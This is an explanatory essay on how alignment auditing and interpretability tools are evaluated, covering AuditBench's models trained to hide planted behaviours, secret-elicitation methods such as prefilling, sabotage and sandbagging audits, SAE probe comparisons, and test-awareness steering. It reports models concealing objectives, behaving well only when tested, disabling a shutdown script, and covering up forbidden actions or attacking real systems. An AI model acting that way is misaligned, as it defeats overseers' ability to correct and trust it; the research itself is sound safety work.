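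Marks and colleagues proposed this kind of test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model's objective was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring to get high scores in training, and they trained it to conceal this. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

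Four teams are too few to measure a success rate. If every team had the same chance of success, three successes out of four would be consistent with a chance anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The same people can't repeat the test because they know the answer, and there are few expert auditors to replace them.

In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), AI agents played the game instead. Each agent could talk to the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. In one run, these tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and a check confirmed it. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. Agents tended to fixate on an early idea, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%.

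Anthropic reports that both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning. This doesn't show how much internal tools would help an investigator who can't see the training data. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents their natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in English. These agents found the root cause of the model's misbehaviour more effectively than agents with the comparison tools, and could find it without the training data. The descriptions sometimes contained false details, but these usually fitted the theme of the text. An investigator can tolerate such errors because she can check a lead by questioning the model.

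All of this evidence comes from one model with one hidden objective. Anthropic also developed its 2025 agents on the same game it used to test them, so the 13% and 42% may overstate how well the agents would do on other models.

### Fifty-six models with secrets

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare tools on a wider range of models. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flatters every user, another invents citations about AI safety, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of teaching the model to conceal it, and trained a model for each of the four combinations, making 56 in all.

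They planted a behaviour by training the model either on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows it (plus 3,000 ordinary ones) or on 40,000 invented documents reporting that an AI called PRISM-4 has it. The documents work because a model trained on descriptions of PRISM-4's habits adopts them when told it is PRISM-4.

Many of the resulting models admitted their behaviour when asked, so the researchers collected these confessions and had another model rewrite them as answers that didn't reveal the behaviour. The milder concealment training taught the models to imitate the rewritten answers, and the stricter version also penalised the original confessions. In a March 2026 summary, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that before this step, models trained on documents confessed about 51% of the time and those trained on conversations about 9%. After the stricter training, the rates were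 about 2% and 1%.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It could always chat with the model under study, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any guess matched the planted behaviour. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

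Some tools need no access to the model's internals:

- Prefilling lets the investigator write the first words of the model's answer, which the model then has to continue.
- User sampling has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's.
- Text completion has the model continue a piece of text outside the chat format.
- Petri, an automated tester, supplies summaries of 50 suspicious conversations that it has already had with the model.

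In "assisted" versions of the first three, a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts and returns all the results at once.

There were also five internal tools. Two steer the model by adding a direction to its activations, one towards honesty and the other towards the state it is in when a prefilled answer pushes it to confess. The others were a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an activation oracle and the logit lens. The logit lens applies the model's final step to activations from a middle layer, skipping the layers in between, to show which tokens the model would predict at that stage.

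These are the overall success rates that the paper gives:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The effect of the internal tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

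| Training | Average change with an internal tool |
|---|---|
| Documents, milder concealment | +6.7 points |
| Conversations, milder concealment | Less than 1 point |
| Documents, stricter concealment | −3.5 points |
| Conversations, stricter concealment | −3.8 points |

These changes almost cancel out, so on average the five internal tools made practically no difference. But steering towards honesty did so badly that it lowered the average. The other four averaged about three points better than ordinary chat, which is still far less than the gain from the assisted techniques.

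Assisted text completion also succeeded mainly on the two groups of models trained on documents, where it found the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs. Its overall figure was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the other two groups. Asking a model to continue a document is a good way to recover what it learned from documents, but an auditor can't count on that advantage with a different kind of model. On the hardest group, the models trained on conversations with stricter concealment, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

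The SAE sometimes helped. One behaviour is to express scepticism about proposals to regulate AI when a user discusses specific legislation. In the model trained on documents with milder concealment, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat. With the SAE, the investigator saw items about AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy and found the behaviour in 8 runs. However, the activation oracle led to 14 successes, and assisted prefilling and assisted text completion, which don't require access to the model's internals, led to 15 each.

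No internal tool helped find contextual optimism, a behaviour in which the model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Assisted user sampling, in which the model writes the user's side of a conversation, revealed it in 15 of 16 runs on one of the two models with milder concealment and 14 of 16 on the other. These models produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies.

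### Clues that the investigator didn't use

Running the full investigator is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without it. They gave a language model a tool's output, told it the hidden behaviour and asked whether the output was strong evidence of that behaviour. Tools that did well in this test often failed to improve the investigator's success rate, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

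One model has the hidden habit of cheating on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE returned an item about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This is a good clue for someone who already knows about the habit, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for that kind of cheating. The investigator made similar mistakes without internal tools. Petri's summaries accurately described a model that becomes more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the investigator mistook this for sycophancy.

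The investigator sometimes hardly used a tool, and it never tried plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. With Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did without them, and in half of those runs it tested ideas taken from the summaries. The summaries helped it identify a model that defers to users who are wrong, which it did in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But it recognised an excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 without the summaries.

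A tool can therefore have a low success rate in AuditBench even when its output contains something useful. A more capable investigator might have recognised the programming clue, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve. The test also limited three internal tools (the SAE, the oracle and the logit lens) to 50 fixed, generic prompts, so an investigator that became suspicious could not apply them to a conversation about legislation. People might also rank the tools differently. Anthropic warns that its agents sometimes struggle where a person would not, for example by losing track during a long investigation.

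A game with a human investigator shows how evidence from a tool can fail to reach its user. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two harmless versions. An automated tester held about 2,100 conversations with the models. Bowman, who does this job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly.

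The tester's overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations nearly always identified the sabotage, but this evidence was lost when it summarised thousands of them, partly because all five models misbehaved in other ways. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores. The audit relied on the models' behaviour, not their internals, and it was an easy case because the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide.

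### Asking a model to finish the sentence

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared internal tools with questioning more directly. They trained three kinds of model to use a secret but deny knowing it:

- A Taboo model, like the one in the test of activation oracles, hints at a secret word.
- Another model obeys an instruction written in base64, such as to reply in Polish, but won't reveal what the instruction says.
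- The third answers questions as if it knew whether the user is a man or a woman, and denies knowing.

A smaller language model had to guess the secret from one exchange plus whatever a tool provided. For the SAE, the researchers had to choose which active items to show it. They scored each item as

average activation × log(1/*d*)

where *d* is the share of a large body of text on which the item is active. An item with an activation of 5 that is active half the time scores 5 × log 2 ≈ 3.5. One with an activation of 2 that is active once in a thousand cases scores 2 × log 1,000 ≈ 13.8, so the rarer item ranks higher.

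On ordinary prompts, the SAE and the logit lens raised the guesser's success rate in most settings. As a good control, the researchers took the same kind of information from the original model, before it had learned the secret. The improvement then disappeared or became a disadvantage, except in the base64 case, where the original model could already decode some of the text. This is good evidence that the tools picked up something connected with the secret.

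The most effective methods didn't need access to the model's internals, though. If the investigator starts the model's answer with "My secret is:", the model tends to complete the sentence truthfully. Such methods revealed the secret more than 90% of the time for the base64 and gender models. They worked less well on Taboo, because training had strongly suppressed the secret English word, but asking for the word in another language improved the results considerably.

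Internal tools helped less when someone asked the model for the secret directly. A model can refuse to answer without using the secret, so its activations may not contain the secret at that moment. The tools are more useful on prompts that make the model use the secret, but its answers may then reveal it too, as the hints in Taboo do.

If questions alone can reveal a secret, an internal tool that also reveals it may have added nothing. *Pando* (2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder and tries to separate the tool's contribution from that of the questions. It trains models to follow a known decision tree, limits how many questions an investigator may ask, controls whether the models explain themselves, and measures how well the investigator can predict their behaviour. This can show whether investigators predict better with an internal tool than with the same number of questions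 alone.

A method that needs no internal access is useful to someone who only wants to find the hidden behaviour, because, as Cywiński and colleagues note, outside auditors usually can't see a company's weights or activations. But questioning a model isn't always enough. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues studied models that deliberately did badly on tests. Sheshadri and colleagues report that auditors could not identify these models by questioning alone.

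### Do planted behaviours leave larger traces?

Planting a behaviour usually means training a finished model on a small, one-sided set of examples. Minder and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that such training can leave signs of its subject in the model's activations. A tool that works by detecting these signs might miss a behaviour that developed gradually during months of varied training.

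For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and gender models without adding unrelated conversations. This biased the activations towards the secrets and made internal tools look unrealistically good at finding the Taboo word. For the final version, they added ten unrelated examples for every one that taught the secret.

Planting a behaviour can also introduce unintended faults. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their models with stricter concealment answered a question and then invented the user's reply. On average, 11.2% of the examples used to train the stricter concealment had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. The worst-affected model invented a reply in 66.3% of its answers to a set of test prompts. Correcting the data and retraining the models reduced the figure to 0.6%, and the researchers then repeated the experiments. Without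 the correction, a tool might have helped or distracted the investigator by picking up a fault unrelated to the planted behaviour.

A planted behaviour can be harder to find than a natural one, because the researchers may have trained the model to deny it. A natural flaw might show up in ordinary use because nothing taught the model to hide it. AuditBench shows how much these training choices matter. For the same 14 behaviours, averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with milder concealment, but in only 22.2% on those trained on conversations with stricter concealment. Nobody knows which group, if either, is more like a future model with a dangerous goal of its own.

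### What is a clean result worth?

A company that audits a new model wants to know how much a search that finds nothing should reassure it. Suppose that 20 of every 100 models have a dangerous hidden behaviour, and that a tool finds 60% of such behaviours and never raises a false alarm. The tool then finds 12 of the 20 and misses 8. The other 80 models also get a clean result, so 88 models pass the audit and 8 of them have the behaviour. In a formula:

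P(behaviour | clean result) = (0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 9%

The clean result cuts the risk from 20% to about 9%, which is worth having but far from proof that nothing is there. The remaining risk depends heavily on the detection rate:

| Share of hidden behaviours the tool finds | Risk left after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 22% | about 16% |
| 60% | about 9% |
| 87% | about 3% |

The lowest rate is close to the average success on AuditBench's hardest group, and the highest is close to the best tool's success on its easiest group. So an auditor who doesn't know which group a new model resembles can't say whether the risk of hidden behaviour after a clean result is 3% or 16%.

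False alarms have little effect on the meaning of a clean result, but they make a flag much less reliable. If the tool with the 60% detection rate also flags 10% of harmless models, 72 harmless models pass along with the 8 bad ones, and the risk after a clean result is 10%. The tool also flags 8 harmless models along with the 12 bad ones, so 40% of its alarms are false.

AuditBench can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. The investigator also has to submit ten guesses for each model, so even a harmless one would be accused ten times. The sabotage game included two harmless models, and Bowman put the chance that each was a saboteur at under 50%, but two models are too few to estimate a rate.

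Repeating a search that found nothing may not help much either, because failures tend to concentrate on the same behaviours. With ordinary chat alone, AuditBench's investigator recognised the concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but the deference to users in only 17. If each search had an independent 60% chance of finding the behaviour, a second clean result would lower the risk from 9% to about 4%. But if a tool misses a behaviour because its prompts never cause the model to show it, repeating the search with those prompts won't find it, and the risk will stay at 9%.

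## Is it enough that a tool is useful?

Some researchers want to judge interpretability tools in general by their results, as auditing games do. They would pick a task that people care about for its own sake, such as detecting harmful requests, and compare the tool with the simplest method that might work. They would consider a tool that wins worth having even if its account of the network is incomplete. Researchers have run several such comparisons on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and simpler methods have usually won.

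### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks*, looked for a task where SAEs should have an advantage. An ordinary linear probe multiplies every number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Because it has thousands of weights to adjust, it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe that uses only a few SAE items has fewer weights, so it is less likely to do this. If each item stands for a real concept, the sparse probe should be more accurate when the prompts change.

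The Google DeepMind team tested this on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts, taking harmful requests from one public collection and harmless instructions from another. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks, text meant to get a harmful request past a model's refusals. They also put harmful-looking text inside harmless tasks, such as counting its words. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and harmless tasks that were absent from the training prompts.

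The score was the AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a harmful prompt above a harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and over 0.999 on the new ones. A probe with a single SAE item could not fit the training prompts. With about 20 items, the sparse probes scored nearly perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe.

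Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations. On familiar kinds of prompt, these probes scored only 0.0018 lower than probes trained on the real activations. On the new prompts they scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower when the SAE had the extra training. So the SAE had lost information that mattered mainly for the new prompts.

This doesn't show whether the SAEs were badly trained or the prediction was wrong. "Harmful intent" may not be a combination of a few concepts. If it is, the dictionary may lack some of those concepts or blur them. The dictionary could also contain items for accidental patterns, which a sparse probe would pick up as readily as the real ones. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of causes, and say they are now less sure that even a perfect SAE should have won.

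The SAEs did help with the experiment itself. In an early version, one of the items that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The team checked the data and found that only the harmless prompts included questions, which they might never have noticed without the SAEs. They removed this and other accidental differences before training the final probes, and the removal helped the linear probe too.

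### When does a dictionary win?

A single task can be unrepresentative, so *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes across a wide variety of datasets, including under difficult conditions such as very little training data, wrong labels and a change in the kind of text. SAE probes performed best on some datasets, mainly when many labels were wrong or when a single item matched the concept well.

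Counting such wins overstates a method's value. Two equally good probes would each win on about half the datasets by chance, and that would not justify building both. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tried a stricter test with ensembles, which combine several methods. If SAEs detect something that the other methods miss, adding them to an ensemble should improve it. Kantamneni and colleagues could not design an ensemble with SAEs that consistently beat the best ensembles without them.

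They also found simpler ways to do the jobs that SAEs seemed good at. A researcher can find accidental patterns in a dataset without an SAE, by looking at the texts that most activate a linear probe. Bricken and colleagues had reported that SAE probes were slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse, because they could use each feature's strongest activation anywhere in the prompt. According to Smith and colleagues, Kantamneni's team found that these probes did not systematically beat a probe that uses attention to combine information from different positions.

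In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels call their new results "substantially more negative" than those in an earlier post. They also question whether reconstruction error, which SAE developers had been trying to reduce, is a good guide to usefulness.

Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection* argues that such evaluations mostly use clean labels and data that change little between training and test, so they may underestimate how well SAEs work in real use. This is a reasonable worry about benchmarks in general, but it applies less to these two studies, because Smith and colleagues changed the collections, the jailbreaks and the harmless tasks, and Kantamneni and colleagues included corrupted labels.

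Kantamneni and colleagues cite three successes from 2024, in which researchers used SAEs to remove bias from a classifier, to find faults in a model that scores answers by human preference, and to stop a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text). In the last case, SAEs beat the alternatives when labelled data were scarce. But each study examined only one example, and not all of them used strong baselines. SAEs and natural language autoencoders have a better record when nobody knows beforehand what to look for, and both have helped in searches for a hidden objective. A linear probe can't replace either tool in such a search, because training one requires labelled examples of the thing being sought.

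### Changing a model's behaviour

Smith and colleagues list *AxBench* (Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study of steering models by adding or subtracting directions, among the studies with negative results for SAEs. A more consequential comparison came from an audit of a commercial model, the main example in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. A team led by Jack Lindsey looked for a direction that represented this awareness. The simplest way to find one is to record activations for two prompts, one that looks like a test and one that doesn't, and take the difference. If the activations are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the difference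 is (2, 0). Subtracting it from an activation of (2.5, 4) in a later test gives (0.5, 4), which removes most of the first number and leaves the second unchanged.

When the direction was subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The best direction came from a single pair of prompts, and directions from SAEs did no better, despite years of work on SAEs.

The 8% is hard to interpret. Subtracting the direction may have revealed what the model does when it doesn't suspect a test, or it may have disrupted the model enough to cause new misbehaviour. Google DeepMind describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty of this kind of work. One check is to subtract random directions of the same size. If the misbehaviour rate stays near zero, general disruption is a less likely cause, but the chosen direction could still represent something besides awareness of the test.

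People who edit models with the help of circuits need fair comparisons too. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present CircuitKIT, a software library that finds circuits and then uses them to edit a model. For each kind of edit, it provides alternatives that work under the same budget:

| Edit | What the circuit determines | Alternatives |
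|---|---|---|
| Pruning | Which attention heads and neurons to remove | Choose by the size of the weights, or by a gradient-based estimate of the effect on the loss |
| Quantisation (storing weights less precisely) | Which parts keep their full precision | Treat all parts alike, or protect a random selection |
| Selective fine-tuning | Which weights further training can change | Train a random selection of the same size, or train every weight |

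How much a tool's success shows depends on the alternative it is compared with. Beating a random selection shows only that the circuit scores contain some information about which parts matter. For pruning, the gradient-based estimate is a stronger baseline, because it already measures importance without identifying a circuit for any particular behaviour.

Seth and colleagues ran each of their editing studies with one random seed, and they leave measuring how much the results vary between searches to future work. This is a serious gap, because repeated searches often return different circuits. Even a consistent advantage would not confirm that the circuit is a correct explanation. A list of a model's most heavily used parts could guide pruning well without showing how those parts work together.

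### Three views of what to aim for

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind no longer tries to fully reverse-engineer networks and now calls its approach pragmatic. The team thinks a project should start from a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, such as preventing models from acting differently during tests. The researchers then choose a proxy task, something they can measure on today's models that would indicate progress towards the goal. They try the simplest methods first, including prompts, probes and reading what the model writes as it reasons. Researchers may also explore without a proxy task, but the team tries to decide within two weeks whether the exploration is productive.

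The Google DeepMind team argues mainly from its own work on SAEs. It spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active items. Nobody could say how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful, so the team learned little from these improvements. It learned much more from the experiment on harmful requests. The team also lists obstacles to complete reverse-engineering, such as backup mechanisms that hide the effect of an intervention, and reconstruction errors that show no sign of disappearing. It still regards the ambitious programme as "one bet among several", but would judge it by its results on tasks.

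*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case where the team didn't need tools that read the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems one at a time and learned that the computer would shut it down before it had finished them all. It could prevent this by disabling a script, and it sometimes did, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

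This is hard to improve on as a way to fix the behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the cause was harmless confusion. A model that wanted to finish its problems but obeyed sufficiently firm orders would also have complied. Keeping the script intact doesn't require telling these explanations apart, but predicting what the model will do without such an order does.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse networks, defends the aim of fully understanding how networks work. He argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is going on. He points to progress, including his own team's, in finding circuits that are simpler and more rigorously faithful. His case would be stronger if Cammarata turned out to be right that most neurons in large models already have one main job.

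Research driven by curiosity can also prove useful in ways that nobody planned. Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives several examples of interpretability leading to better models. The discovery of induction heads, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in a text, helped researchers design better versions of an alternative to the transformer. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the uses of a theory before inventing it. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected work might produce the largest breakthroughs and says some of the field should pursue it. But it expects too many researchers to choose such work anyway because they enjoy it.

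Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, reject the ambitious aim for a different reason. They doubt that compact mechanisms exist. A network's abilities might depend on so many small regularities that no short description could capture them. One sceptic commented on Google DeepMind's post that the team's disappointment was "entirely foreseeable".

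Evidence from small networks is mixed on whether short explanations exist. The network that added numbers on a circle had a compact mechanism, but arithmetic is unusually tidy. For the network that found the largest of four numbers, Gross and colleagues found a short explanation of the main mechanism but not of why the small errors mostly failed to reinforce one another. A language model may have short explanations for some behaviours and none for others. The pragmatic approach is worth trying whichever view is right.

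### A good score for the wrong reason

The main objection to judging tools by their usefulness is that a signal can be informative on a task while the explanation behind it may still be wrong. This matters when conditions change, as the question marks in Smith's data illustrate. A probe that treated questions as harmless would have done well on the original prompts, but it would then have classified "How do I get into my neighbour's email?" as harmless.

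Pragmatists respond by including changed conditions in the test, as Smith and colleagues did. The linear probe kept its nearly perfect score on jailbreaks and harmless tasks absent from its training data, although nobody had worked out how Gemma represents harmful intent. The SAE probes were easier to read but generalised worse. So a readable explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a tool to work in new conditions.

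This is a good reply for changes that researchers can anticipate. It is less helpful when they can't get examples in advance, as with future models, which Google DeepMind expects to differ from today's in many ways. The team warns about a lie detector that only detects explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark of such cases but miss a model that deceives strategically. An accurate account of the mechanism would reveal this weakness before anyone had an example of such a model. But an inaccurate account might hide it, and many published accounts of mechanisms have turned out to be incomplete or wrong.

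The pragmatists also deny that tasks have to be separate from understanding. A researcher can turn an explanation into a prediction that might fail and make that prediction the task. For example, if a single direction controls a model's refusals, removing it should make the model answer harmful requests. This is a much better test of understanding than a probe's score, but it doesn't rule out other explanations, because removing the direction could have the same effect even if it carries several things besides refusal.

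*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* predicts that in practice researchers will pursue scores at the expense of understanding. It calls the natural language autoencoder a failure by both standards, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given statement and the tool may invent the thoughts it is supposed to detect. The verdict on results is too harsh, given how well agents with the tool did in the auditing game. The risk of invented thoughts is real, but how much it matters depends on how the tool is used. An investigator can check an invented lead and drop it, while an automatic monitor that raises or suppresses alarms based on invented thoughts could do harm before anyone checked.

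A probe used to filter harmful requests may only need to work, as long as people keep testing it on new jailbreaks. Its success at filtering doesn't by itself justify a claim about why a model did something, or about what it would do in a situation that nobody can set up as a test.

### When the answer matters and nobody has it

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it, too, had changed its priorities. It had mainly worked towards a full understanding of networks by splitting them into parts. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved towards research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that models don't mention in their writing and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on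 how models think and generalise, including at levels of description other than individual parts.

One reason is that written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can solve hard problems without writing down the steps can also plan something harmful without leaving a written trace, though neither finding shows that a model is hiding anything. Google DeepMind's team explained the shutdown case by reading the model's reasoning, so the pragmatists' easiest method may be the one that becomes less reliable. Lindsey concludes that the need for tools that inspect activations directly has become more urgent.

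The other main reason is that AI systems have misbehaved outside planned experiments. Lindsey mentions cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. His team has helped investigate recent cybersecurity incidents, including one during testing by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Alignment* page also lists a report of 9 October 2026 on unintended actions during evaluations and internal use.

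These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. If a model breaks into a real company's server during a security exercise, it may have believed the server was part of the exercise, or it may have known the server was real and carried on. Better instructions and a properly isolated test might prevent a repeat of a mistake, but if the model knew, the developers have a problem with the model itself. A tool that reports "believes this is a simulation" could change what the developers do next and what they tell the public. Nobody planted the behaviour, so they have no known answer to check the report against.

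Investigators can still look for other evidence. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders and found cases where the model seemed to believe it was being evaluated but didn't say so. They corroborated their findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt.

A second tool that reads the same activations is the weaker check, because it can make the same mistake as the first. For instance, both might respond to artificial-looking prompts whether or not the model infers anything from them. Changing the prompt tests the model's behaviour instead. In the imagined break-in, investigators could rerun the exercise many times with clear evidence that the server belongs to a real company. If the model then stops, it becomes more likely that it originally attacked because it mistakenly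 believed it was in a simulation, though a model that behaves well because it suspects an investigation would also stop. If it carries on while the tool still indicates a belief in a simulation, the investigators have reason to doubt the tool.
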